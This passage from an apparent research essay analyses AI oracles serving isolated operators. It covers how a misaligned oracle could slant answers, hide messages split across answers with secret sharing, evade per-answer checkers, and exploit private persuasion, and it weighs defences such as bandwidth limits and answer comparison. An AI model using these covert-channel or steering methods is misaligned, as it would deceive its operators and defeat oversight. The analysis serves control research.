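The slanted answers in the chip example help the chip only if their effects combine somewhere after the operators pass them on. Often nobody needs to arrange this, because several answers affect the same purchase. The buyer doesn't know that the answers came from one oracle and doesn't decode anything.

Answers could also combine by carrying pieces of a message, such as a secret that one operator's question revealed. A person or another machine would then have to collect the pieces and put them together. Limiting the information in each answer is a strong defence against such messages but a weak one against the effects of operators acting on the answers. If the bank asks whether to lend and the oracle answers "yes", the answer carries at most one bit but may still get a factory built.

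### A plant whose workers did not know its purpose

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept most of its workers ignorant of what they were making. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was the only person who knew about all of it. Workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors.

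One of the project's plants, Y-12 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the much more common uranium-238. About 10,000 young women operated its 1,152 separating machines, or calutrons, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. An account published by Y-12 describes an operator adjusting knobs on a control panel to maximize one machine's output. According to the Energy Department's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018), most of the women knew only that the work was vital to the war effort. They learned its purpose on 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima.

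The calutrons produced 140 pounds of uranium-235 in 1944 and 1945, enough for one bomb. That was an average of about 55 grams per machine, or 6 grams per operator. Neither amount was enough for a weapon, and a visitor who inspected one control panel could not have told what the uranium was for.

The women ran the machines more efficiently than scientists did, even though they didn't know what the work was for. The National Park Service suggests that this was partly because the women reported problems to a supervisor when a scientist would have tried to fix them. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of a task has less reason to depart from the instructions. An oracle's operators might likewise follow a sound answer more faithfully if they had no theory about where it led.

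But the planners at Oak Ridge could see what was happening. Supervisors heard about faults, and Groves could change the project's pace and priorities. When the planners tried to manage without seeing the work, the results were poor. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that scientists at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the Oak Ridge staff never got it right. Emilio Segrè, another physicist, finally insisted on going to see what they were doing.

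Segrè found workers wheeling around a large container of uranium in water, and learned that they meant to handle the purified material the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. It had not allowed for the water, which slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at causing fission. In water, perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a deadly reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos knew enough to prevent this, but none of them had known how Oak Ridge was storing the material.

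Feynman then went through the plant and found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but missed more boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. Too much uranium in one place can start a reaction, and a wall between two stores doesn't necessarily prevent it. A store that would be safe alone may therefore be unsafe next to another, and only someone who knows about both rooms can tell. Nobody had planned this combination, so harmless parts can add up to something harmful even if no oracle intends it.

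### One adviser to competing landlords

A U.S. lawsuit resembles the chip example more closely, because it concerns separate advice to separate businesses. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their rents and leases, and that its software used this information to advise their rivals. The department put RealPage's share of the market for such software at about 80 percent.

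The lawsuit alleged that landlords shared sensitive information through the software and, separately, that they agreed to let one system align their prices. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a filing that explains the case and its settlement, describes "guardrails", rules that overrode the software's ordinary calculations and tended to push rents above competitive levels. The department also alleged that RealPage encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically and had advisers monitor whether they complied.

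RealPage said the claims were "devoid of merit" (Fortune, 2024). Landlords received new recommendations every day but did not have to follow them (Fortune, 2025).

Advice can do little harm to renters when one landlord follows it and considerable harm when all of them do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landlord loses 2 percent of its tenants for every 1 percent it adds to the rent, and gains 1.5 percent for every 1 percent its rivals add. A landlord that alone raises its rent by 10 percent loses 20 percent of its tenants, and its income falls to 1.10 × 0.80, or 88 percent of what it was. Most landlords would soon reverse the increase. If every landlord raises the rent by 10 percent, renters who shop around find higher rents everywhere, so each landlord loses only 5 percent of its tenants and its income rises to 1.10 × 0.95, or 104.5 percent of what it was.

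The higher rents are unstable because a landlord with empty apartments could do even better by keeping its old rent while the others raised theirs, which would bring it 15 percent more tenants. So it matters whether RealPage monitored landlords and made its recommendations hard to reject. The oracle in the chip example has an easier task because each of its answers benefits the operator who receives it. The insurer, for example, gains nothing by rejecting a sound grading of fire risk.

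Some critics think one adviser could align prices even without private data. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, argues that collecting competitors' data and setting common pricing rules could each restrain competition independently. In its example, RealPage's software recommends an arbitrary 20 percent increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord expects its rivals to have received similar advice, so it can safely raise its rent by 10 percent. The institute adds that a recommendation may influence even a landlord who rejects it, so counting acceptances understates the software's effect.

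This example is the closest the RealPage dispute comes to steering without feedback, but it is hypothetical. It also relies on landlords knowing that their rivals use the same adviser. Operator isolation would hide the rivals' recommendations from landlords, but not the fact that they share an adviser.

### What the RealPage settlement separates

The Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, under which RealPage pays no damages to the government and admits no wrongdoing. The terms are relevant to oracles because the department had to decide which connections between an adviser and its clients were dangerous. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the main terms in the *Competitive Impact Statement* and the Justice Department's announcement.

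| What RealPage must do | What this restricts |
|---|---|
| Stop using competitors' private data, with limited exceptions, when calculating a recommendation | News from one landlord reaching another landlord's answer |
| Train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Recent feedback |
| Keep geographic detail finer than a state out of its models | Knowledge of a particular local market |
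| Stop using the same substitute data for different owners in one area | Similar answers produced by shared inputs |
| Let each landlord set its own limits for accepting prices automatically | The adviser's hold over its clients' decisions |
| Keep pricing strategies and trends drawn from private data out of its meetings | Contact between landlords |

The rule on substitute data covers buildings with too little rental history of their own. The department wanted to keep the software from filling that gap with the same figures for competing landlords, which could lead them to similar prices. It treated a common input as a means of coordination, even if no landlord learned anything about another. Twenty copies of one model also have much in common, and operator isolation does not remove these common inputs.

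The settlement still lets a single adviser serve competing landlords. The American Antitrust Institute questioned whether the settlement would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules, and whether having to use old data would limit the company much when recent local rents are available from public sources. It also pointed out that landlords can enter what they have learned about their rivals. An oracle's operators could likewise include what they have learned about one another in their questions.

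The Justice Department considered eight submissions and stood by the agreement (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). A monitor will oversee RealPage's compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

Nine states are still pursuing a separate suit against RealPage, and a court has just refused to dismiss it (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). Another suit, in the District of Columbia, will no longer go to trial on 29 March 2027 as planned (Monterose, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, 2026).

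Renters began filing their own suits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. These defendants deny wrongdoing, the court has not ruled on the allegations, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market. These estimates come from a settlement, so they are weak evidence of how much the software raised rents.

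If the Justice Department's allegations are true, RealPage had excellent feedback. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), from a proposed settlement with the property manager Pinnacle, describes landlords sending RealPage daily details of how many leases tenants had renewed, on what terms and at what price. RealPage could therefore see how renters responded and adjust its next recommendation. The department also alleged that landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's meetings, which would mean they weren't fully isolated from one another.

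Groves's organisation had feedback too. Oak Ridge shows that a planner can coordinate people who know little of one another's work, and the RealPage allegations describe coordination through separate advice, but neither case shows that anyone can do this without feedback.

### Splitting a message into meaningless pieces

The effects of separate answers can combine without being hidden, but a message has to get past anyone checking the answers. An oracle could use what cryptographers call secret sharing, splitting the message so that no single answer contains any of it.

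Suppose the message is the four bits 1011. The oracle tosses a coin four times and gets 0110, which becomes the first piece. It makes the second piece by copying the first and flipping every bit where the message has a 1, which gives 1101. Someone with both pieces can recover 1011 by writing 0 wherever they agree and 1 wherever they differ.

The first piece is random, so it contains no information about the message. The second piece, 1101, contains none by itself either. For each of the sixteen possible four-bit messages, exactly one result of the coin tosses would have produced 1101. All sixteen results were equally likely, so someone who sees only 1101 still has no reason to prefer one message to another.

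*Thinking inside the box* suggested having independent experts look for hidden content, but experts who examine answers one at a time, however skilled, cannot find a message that exists only in the relationship between two answers. They may also see messages that aren't there. Feynman's wife once sent him a shopping list that included litharge and glycerine, which she wanted for making cement, and the wartime censor removed it, taking it for a code without a key.

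The method extends to any number of pieces. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir showed how to protect a piece of data in the same way by giving each person a single number.

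The simplest version uses a straight line to share a number among, say, twenty people so that any two can recover it. If the number is 7, the line has height 7 at position 0 and a random slope, such as 5. Person 1 receives the height at position 1, which is 12, person 2 receives 17, and person 3 receives 22. Together, persons 1 and 3 can work out that the line rises by 10 over two positions, so its slope is 5 and its height at position 0 is 12 − 5, or 7. Person 1 alone knows only one point, and a line through that point could have any height at position 0.

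To make every starting number exactly equally likely, Shamir uses arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p, as a clock wraps around at 12. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of people, so 23 would do here. Person 4's height of 27 then becomes 4. If recovery should require k people, a curve replaces the line:

q(x) = a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>x + … + a<sub>k−1</sub>x<sup>k−1</sup>

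The secret is a<sub>0</sub>, the constant term of a polynomial q of degree at most k − 1. The other coefficients are random, and person i receives q(i). Any k of these values determine q and therefore reveal the secret, but k − 1 of them leave every possible secret equally likely.

If the oracle set k at twelve for its twenty operators, the message would survive the loss of any eight answers, and someone who collected only eleven would learn nothing about it. The scheme handles edited answers less well. If an operator changes an answer, the piece in it may change too, and combining twelve pieces that include a wrong one gives the wrong message. The combiner would need more than twelve pieces to notice the error.

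The oracle also has to produce pieces that match. In the two-piece example, writing the second piece requires the results of the coin tosses. An oracle with a memory would still have them, but after a reset the copy answering the second operator would not, unless separate copies could arrive at the same random bits without communicating.

### Who would put the pieces together?

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* warned that two low-bandwidth oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. The halves can do harm only if someone has both and knows the rule for combining them. Isolated operators never have both, don't know that there is a rule, and have no reason to look for one.

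Someone elsewhere may still combine the answers. If the laboratory publishes its results and the standards body publishes its draft, anyone can obtain both. An ordinary reader would see a list of compounds and a procedure for measuring energy use. To find a message, the reader would have to know which two of the millions of available documents to compare, which features of each carry the bits, and how to combine them. The oracle cannot explain this in a third answer without risking that a checker sees the explanation.

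Another AI system could more plausibly combine the answers, particularly a later version of the same oracle that learns from published text. It might work out the rule because it reasons in a similar way. But the message would be useful only if it contained something the later version didn't already know, such as a bank's confidential plans. The later version would also need some way to act on what it learned. If it too could only answer questions, it would be no more able to act than the original oracle.

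The designers may themselves supply the easiest way to combine the answers. A company that runs an oracle for twenty operators probably keeps a record of all twenty answers, and may use software to check that record for problems. If the software is another copy of the oracle, it has access to every answer and is likely to infer the rule for combining them. The designers would do better to use an unrelated model.

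Effects don't need a combiner of this kind, because chip buyers compare products for reasons of their own.

### How much a thousand answers can carry

Even if someone is willing to combine the answers, the oracle can send information only through its choice among answers an operator would accept. If the operator would accept any of k answers, that choice carries at most log<sub>2</sub> k bits, which is 1 bit for two answers, about 1.585 for three, and 0 for one.

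A thousand answers, each chosen from three acceptable ones, can therefore carry at most

1,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1,585 bits

At eight bits per character, this is 198 characters, or about 35 words of English, though good compression would fit more. That is enough for a password or a brief instruction, but far too little for the program of a large AI system.

Accuracy lowers the limit by removing choices. If 900 of the thousand questions have only one acceptable answer, the other hundred can carry at most 158 bits, or about 20 characters. Designers can also watch how often the oracle picks each option. Suppose an oracle with no message to send would choose the three options 90, 5 and 5 percent of the time. If designers hold it to those proportions, each choice can carry no more than the entropy of that distribution:

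−(0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 log<sub>2</sub> 0.05) ≈ 0.57 bits

A thousand choices then carry at most about 570 bits. Designers would need to learn the usual proportions from a source other than the oracle they are checking.

Splitting the message into pieces that are meaningless on their own uses up much of the remaining capacity. In the two-piece scheme, each piece is as long as the message, so 1,585 bits of choice deliver a message of about 792 bits. Pieces in Shamir's scheme are also as long as the message. If twenty operators receive fifty answers each, each operator's answers can carry about 79 bits, so the whole group can deliver at most 79 bits under his scheme, or about ten characters from a thousand answers.

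| Conditions for a thousand answers | Longest message |
|---|---|
| Three acceptable answers to every question | 1,585 bits |
| The same, with the message in two pieces of equal length | 792 bits |
| The same, with the message shared among twenty operators by Shamir's scheme | 79 bits |
| Only a hundred questions with three acceptable answers, and the message not split | 158 bits |

These limits are firm for a low-bandwidth oracle, because its designers write the list of answers, but much looser for the operators in the chip example. If the university would accept any of a million course outlines, the oracle's choice among them carries up to about 20 bits, and eighty such outlines could carry as much as the thousand three-way answers. There are probably far more than a million acceptable outlines, and nobody can count them. A designer who allows long drafts therefore has no useful upper limit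 on how much information they might carry.

The limits also assume that the combiner receives every choice intact. If half the operators never publish anything, an outside combiner never sees the answers they received. Operators who rewrite drafts in their own words before publishing also erase some of the oracle's choices.

### Questions with one right answer

Feynman had another disagreement with the censor that illustrates the value of a fixed answer. He noticed a pretty pattern in the digits of a fraction, 0.004115226337…, and put them in a letter. The letter came back with a reminder that codes were forbidden. He replied that anyone who did the division would get the same digits, so they carried no more information than the number he had divided by. (The published text prints this as 273, but the digits are those of 1 divided by 243.)

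Feynman chose the divisor himself, but when an operator asks an oracle to divide 1 by 243, the operator has chosen it. The oracle can't hide a message in a correct answer, even one a million digits long, because only one answer is correct, so k is 1 and log<sub>2</sub> 1 is zero.

This works only if someone checks the answer. An oracle that expects nobody to repeat the division could change any digit. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) warns that hard-to-verify answers could let an oracle carry out intricate plans without its user knowing. It recommends connecting computer algebra systems, which calculate mathematical results, to theorem provers, which can check each step of a proof against a fixed set of axioms.

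An oracle has more freedom in choosing a proof than a number, because a theorem can have many valid proofs. Designers could keep the proof inside the machine and release only the checker's verdict that it is valid. The oracle might still withhold a proof it had found, so it could convey at most one bit per theorem through that choice. The operators would lose whatever they could have learned from reading the proof.

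A forecast has more acceptable answers than a calculation but fewer than a draft. Suppose the bank asks how likely the factory is to default on its loan, and any figure from 6.0 to 8.0 percent would be defensible. If the oracle can answer to a tenth of a percentage point, it has 21 acceptable answers, and its choice among them can carry up to 4.4 bits. If software rounds the answer to the nearest whole percent, only three remain, which can carry up to 1.6 bits. The bank loses very little, because the evidence could not support the extra decimal place.

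A question with one checkable answer also prevents the oracle from slanting its answer, since it has nothing to choose. The standards body could ask how much energy a named chip uses on a named workload, then compare the answer with a measurement. But people would have to choose the workload themselves, which is one of the decisions they wanted the draft procedure to help them make.

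## Does keeping operators apart weaken the oracle or help it?

Keeping operators apart stops them from combining pieces of a hidden message, but it also stops them from noticing that the oracle's answers all favour the same chip. Economists have studied a similar trade-off in private persuasion, a model in which one informed sender gives each of several people a separate message.

### Persuading one person

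Private persuasion extends Bayesian persuasion, a model that the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In that model, a sender can learn whether a claim is true, while a receiver can't, and the sender wants the receiver to act either way. Before learning the answer, the sender commits to a rule for choosing messages, and the receiver knows the rule. The receiver reads the message, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the claim is true, and acts if that probability reaches some threshold.

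*Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants clients to adopt its new software. The clients initially think there is a 1/3 chance that the software is good, and they adopt it if they come to think the chance is at least 1/2. If the company always told them the truth, they would adopt it one time in three.

With a single client, the company does better by always recommending good software and also recommending bad software half the time. A client who reads a recommendation then believes that the software is good with probability

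(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

which is just enough. The client adopts the software with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3. The company has doubled its chance of success even though the client knows its rule.

### Separate messages to several people

Suppose there are nine such clients, and the software will spread if five adopt it. A public report persuades all of them or none, so the company still succeeds with probability 2/3.

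The company does better with private reports. If the software is good, the company recommends it to all nine clients. If it is bad, 90 percent of the time the company picks five clients at random and recommends it only to them. Each client receives a recommendation for bad software with probability 0.9 × 5/9, or 1/2, so a recommendation is as convincing as before. But the company now reaches at least five clients with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9, or 14/15.

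Each client adopts bad software no more often than under the public report. The company gains because it now persuades only the five people it needs instead of all nine.

A sender who can coordinate private messages never does worse than with a public one, because it could send everyone the same message. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that private messages are best for the sender, whatever the goals of the sender and receivers. By this reasoning, isolation removes a check on the oracle. Clients who compared their reports would see that only some had received a recommendation, and would know that the software was bad.

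The advantage of addressing people separately shrinks as a plan needs more of them. If the software is good with probability λ and the company needs k of n clients, its best private scheme succeeds with probability λ(n + k)/k, provided that k is at least half of n and the result is below 1. A public report succeeds with probability 2λ. The two are equal when k equals n, because addressing people separately doesn't help when the plan needs everyone. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) shows more generally that the problem reduces to persuading one person if the receivers are all alike and the sender's goal rewards joint action.

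Private messages also lose their advantage if one person holds a veto. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) describes a chief executive who needs four of seven shareholder votes to buy a start-up. The largest shareholder has three votes and four others have one each. If the shareholders start with the same beliefs as the software clients, and each votes based on their own message, private messages win approval with probability 11/12. If the largest shareholder acquires a fourth vote, nothing can pass without that person, and the probability falls to 2/3, the same as for a public message.

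A company that uses an oracle in several departments could likewise require one person to approve every action. But the operators in the chip example belong to separate organisations, so nobody can veto all their actions.

### When the sceptic's message leaks

People often differ in how much persuading they need, and a leak from the hardest to persuade can do the sender the most damage. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example with one seller and three buyers. Buyer i follows a recommendation to buy if

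Pr(recommendation | bad product) ≤ θ<sub>i</sub> × Pr(recommendation | good product)

where θ<sub>i</sub> measures the buyer's tolerance for bad products. The easy buyer has a θ of 1 and will buy even if the seller recommends every bad product. The cautious buyer has a θ of 0.5, and the sceptic has a θ of 0.001.

The seller receives 1 for each sale, and producing s items costs 0.5√s. Its payoff is therefore 0.50 for one sale, 1.29 for two and 2.13 for three. Each extra sale adds more to the payoff than the one before, so the seller wants the buyers to act together.

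The best private scheme recommends a good product to all three buyers. For a bad product, it uses the probabilities in the middle column of this table. The right-hand column shows a second scheme that can still work after a leak.

| Who receives a recommendation for a bad product | Best scheme without leaks | Scheme that survives one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.75 |
| Easy buyer only | 0.5 | 0.125 |
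| Easy and cautious buyers | 0.499 | 0.12475 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Seller's expected payoff | About 0.90 | About 0.22 |

The seller's expected payoff of 0.90 (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.499 × 1.29 + 0.001 × 2.13) depends on the buyers being isolated. When the product is bad, the seller almost always tells the sceptic not to buy, which it never does when the product is good. If the other two buyers saw that message, they would know the product is bad and wouldn't buy it. The seller would then make sales only in the one case in a thousand when it recommends the product to the sceptic too, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.001 × 2.13, or about 0.002.

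A leak from the easy buyer would change nothing, because that buyer always receives a recommendation and so the message contains no information.

For its scheme to survive a leak, the seller must sometimes send discouraging messages about good products. When the product is good, the second scheme tosses a fair coin for each buyer to decide whether to recommend it. In a quarter of these cases, the cautious buyer receives a recommendation and the sceptic does not. With θ = 0.5, the cautious buyer will accept this combination if it occurs in at most an eighth of cases when the product is bad. Under the first scheme, it occurs with probability 0.499 when the product is bad, so the seller divides all its probabilities of recommending a bad product by four to stay within that limit. Its expected payoff falls by the same factor, to about 0.22.

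These payoffs are only for bad products, and the seller may be able to do better than the 0.22 this scheme guarantees. The coin tosses also reduce the payoff from a good product, from 2.13 to an average of 0.94 if nothing leaks. If half of all products were good, the first scheme would average about 1.07 even with the sceptic's leak, and the second about 0.79. Guarding against leaks is therefore worthwhile only if most of the products the seller wants to sell are bad.

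If the seller expects the sceptic to leak, it has a simpler defence, which Haghtalab and colleagues call masking. It always tells the sceptic not to buy. The sceptic's message then reveals nothing about the product, and the expected payoff from a bad product stays at about 0.90 whether or not the message leaks. However, the seller can no longer sell good products to the sceptic. An oracle could similarly give its most suspicious operator a completely neutral answer and slant its answers to the others.

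### How the loss grows with more leaks

The coin-tossing scheme also works if each buyer may see up to k of the other buyers' messages. It then keeps 1/2<sup>k+1</sup> of the best private payoff from a bad product, which is a quarter when k is 1, an eighth when k is 2 and a sixteenth when k is 3.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for some goals no scheme does much better if it must work under every possible pattern of leaks. The loss can double with each additional leak until it equals the loss from making every message public. This takes roughly log<sub>2</sub> n leaks for n people, or about four for twenty, but the proof leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give an exact number.

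The loss grows this quickly only when each extra participant is worth more to the sender than the last. When each is worth less than the last, the loss grows in proportion to k.

Random leaks also harm the sender less than the worst possible ones. If k people chosen at random all show their messages to one other person, the sender can still keep a fixed share of its best private payoff, however large k is. At most one person learns anything from the leak, so the others act as before. A reviewer who sees many answers but can't warn the operators or stop them would therefore do the sender little harm.

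### Readers with overlapping sources

Partial sharing may not hurt the sender. Babichenko and colleagues consider a sender with several channels, each of which reaches some of the receivers. They prove that the sender can do as well as with fully private messages unless one receiver sees every channel that another sees.

Suppose Ana reads newsletters 1 and 2, Ben reads 2 and 3, and Carla reads 1 and 3. The sender can use secret sharing to give Ana a private yes or no, splitting the answer into two pieces and putting one in each of her newsletters. Ben and Carla each see only one piece, so neither learns anything about the answer.

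Few channels are needed. For k people, the sender needs the smallest number of channels m for which

(m choose ⌊m/2⌋) ≥ k

where ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. The required number grows roughly as log k. Six newsletters are enough for twenty people, because there are exactly twenty ways to choose three newsletters out of six. Each person reads a different three, so nobody reads everything that someone else does.

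More sharing can help the sender. In another example from Haghtalab and colleagues, two strict buyers will buy only if they are certain that a product is good, while a third is more lenient. The seller gives the strict buyers matching symbols for a good product and different symbols for a bad one. If the strict buyers compare symbols, they buy every good product. The lenient buyer sees only one of the symbols, learns nothing from it and buys half the bad products. The seller would do worse if the strict buyers stopped comparing.

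The results show that overlapping sources don't guarantee protection. But these schemes only work if readers know the code, so an oracle would struggle to use them on operators who think they are reading ordinary advice.

### What a reset changes

All the private schemes so far depend on one sender choosing all the messages together. To pick exactly five of nine clients, for example, the software company has to know which ones it has already picked. An oracle that keeps its memory could do this, but after a reset, each copy chooses its answer without knowing what the others chose.

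Suppose the oracle persuades each of two operators half the time, and its plan works only if both act. If one random draw decides both answers, the oracle persuades both operators or neither, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.5. If each answer has its own draw, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If one operator is enough, the probability is still 0.5 with a shared draw but rises to 0.75 with separate draws.

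| How the oracle chooses its two answers | Both operators must act | One operator is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent draws | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always persuade exactly one | 0 | 1 |

Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, prove a general version of the result for plans that need joint action. If each extra participant adds more value than the last, the best policy is to make favourable recommendations coincide as often as possible. Resetting the oracle removes the shared random draw it would use to coordinate those recommendations, although a focal point, meaning an option that stands out without any communication, might serve instead.

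A reset weakens the oracle much less when it needs only a few operators. Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) proves that if each additional participant adds less than the one before, independent messages can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best coordinated payoff. For example, suppose the oracle needs one of twenty operators and can persuade each with probability 0.05. A coordinated oracle could always persuade exactly one, while independent copies would persuade at least one with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent.

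The next table applies the software company's numbers to twenty operators. The proposal is good with probability 1/3, and each operator needs to believe that this probability is at least 1/2. In the last two columns, the operators are isolated and each relies on their own message.

| Operators the plan needs | One public message | Isolation, coordinated messages | Isolation, independent messages |
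|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | 67% | 100% | Over 99% |
| Any twelve | 67% | 89% | 50% |
| Any fifteen | 67% | 78% | 35% |
| All twenty | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Isolation without a reset never hurts the oracle in this model and usually helps it. With a reset and no substitute for the shared draw, the oracle does worse than with a public message when it needs twelve or more operators, but much better when it needs only five. In the bottom row, the reset removes almost all the benefit of persuasion, because an honest oracle would also succeed a third of the time.

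Each leaning answer in the chip example helps the chip by itself, so the answers don't need a shared draw. Isolation helps the oracle only by hiding the pattern across these answers, not by making them more persuasive.

### Why Wang reached the opposite result

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, concludes that private messages are never better for the sender than public ones and are sometimes worse. In Wang's example, a drug company wants a committee of regulators to approve a medicine. The company can show its test results to the whole committee or run a separate test for each member.

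Wang's ranking of private and public messages is the reverse of Babichenko and colleagues' because Wang assumes that each member's private message is drawn independently from the same rule. Under this restriction, a sender can't send everyone the same noisy message, so private messages can no longer reproduce a public one. A reset places much the same restriction on an oracle.

Wang's voters also reason more cleverly than the operators in the table, because each knows that their vote matters only when it decides the outcome. If two members must both approve the medicine, a member's vote matters only when the other has voted yes, which suggests that the other also received a favourable message. Two favourable messages are more convincing than one, so the company can send them more often.

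With the same probabilities as in the software example, the company can give each member a favourable message about a bad medicine with probability √0.5, or about 0.71. Both members then approve it with probability 0.71<sup>2</sup>, or 0.5, the same as with a public message. However, this works only if each member expects the other to vote according to their message. A member who doesn't expect this can rely only on their own favourable message and believes the medicine is good with probability 0.41, which is too low for them to approve it. Both might therefore vote no, and private messages would do worse than a public one.

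The 0.25 in the earlier calculation therefore assumes that each operator relies on its own answer. That assumption is reasonable for an insurer and a laboratory making separate decisions, but less so for members of one standards committee who each consult the oracle before a vote.

### How well the model fits an oracle

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies Bayesian persuasion to a misaligned AI. A person has to guess the answers to several yes-or-no questions. The AI knows the answers but wants the person to guess "yes" as often as possible, and the person knows the AI's rule for choosing messages. When the AI uses the rule that produces the most "yes" guesses, the person gets at most one and a half times as many answers right as by guessing without the AI. If the questions are unrelated, the person gains nothing from the AI's messages.

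People in this model never do worse on average than they would by ignoring the AI, because they know the AI's rule and allow for it. Real operators don't know an oracle's rule, so a bank that takes a slanted answer at face value could end up worse off than if it had never asked. The model may therefore understate how much an oracle could harm people who trust it.

Assuming that buyers know the seller's rule also makes leaks more powerful than they would be in practice. The sceptic's message ruins the seller's scheme only because the other buyers know that the seller never discourages anyone from buying a good product. An operator who saw one neutral answer to someone else's question would learn very little from it. The payoffs of 0.90, 0.002 and 0.22 are therefore a poor guide to how much a real leak would weaken an oracle.

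In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a language model explains during the conversation how it chooses its messages, so it doesn't need to commit to a rule beforehand. This makes the approach easier to apply to chatbots, but an isolated operator who sees only one answer can't check whether the oracle follows the rule it describes.

Without a commitment that people can verify, private messages might even work less well than a public one. Someone may be willing to adopt a standard only if others will too, and with a public recommendation, each person knows that the others have read it. An oracle can tell each isolated operator that it has given everyone the same advice, but none of them can confirm this.

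The sender in these models also knows how sure each person must be before acting. The best schemes leave no margin, so a client who needed to be 51 percent sure instead of 50 would never adopt the software. A cautious sender can leave a margin and lose few adoptions. If the company recommends bad software to a single client 40 percent of the time instead of 50, a recommendation raises the client's belief that the software is good to about 56 percent, and the chance of adoption falls only from 67 to 60 percent. An oracle without feedback could leave such a margin if it knew roughly how cautious its operators were. It would still have trouble with operators who have private information, a situation that *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) addresses.

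People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, either. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) allows for other ways of forming beliefs and lets the sender choose both a message and a framing, such as how the sender describes itself. Framing gives an oracle another way to influence people, which the calculations above leave out.

Two conclusions hold even if the operators don't update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An oracle that can coordinate its answers has at least as many options when it can address operators separately, though giving everyone the same answer privately may not work as well as giving it publicly. Operators are also less likely to act together when their answers are drawn independently than when they share a single draw.

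### Letting some operators compare answers

If isolation hides a pattern, designers might compromise by letting a few operators compare answers. Kerman and colleagues tested this on the nine software clients, each of which now received the reports of all its contacts before deciding.

| Contact between clients | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four separate pairs, with one client alone | 8/9 (89%) |
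| A circle, in which each client sees two neighbours' reports | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everyone sees every report | 2/3 (67%) |

Pairing clients slightly weakens the company, because two clients who share everything always act alike, so the company can no longer choose any five it likes. In a circle, each client sees more reports than in a pair, but the company regains all its power because no client sees everything a neighbour sees. Kerman and colleagues find similar reversals in networks built around a few well-connected people. The company loses the whole advantage of private messages only when all nine clients compare reports.

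The company can exploit the circle because it knows exactly who talks to whom. An oracle's designers could keep that secret from the oracle and wait until it has replied before randomly choosing which operators will compare answers. The oracle would then have to prepare for many possible comparisons, as in the leak-resistant schemes, and might have to slant its answers less.

The case for comparing answers is stronger in the chip example, because operators can spot a suspicious pattern without knowing the oracle's rule. Suppose four chips are equally good, and an honest oracle would favour one at random, independently for each answer. Two operators' answers would favour the same chip a quarter of the time, so a match would be weak evidence of steering. Five operators' answers would all favour the same chip with probability 4 × (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.4 percent, so a match among all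 five would be a good reason to investigate.

Agreement alone wouldn't prove that the oracle was steering, since honest answers would also agree if one chip were better. Designers could check for steering by asking an unrelated model the same questions.

Operators who exchange full answers may also assemble a hidden message from its pieces. They can avoid most of this risk by reporting only which of the four chips each answer favours. Each report then carries at most 2 bits, or 40 bits for all twenty operators, which is enough to show the pattern but leaves very little room for a message.

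## Can separate copies settle on the same plan without talking?

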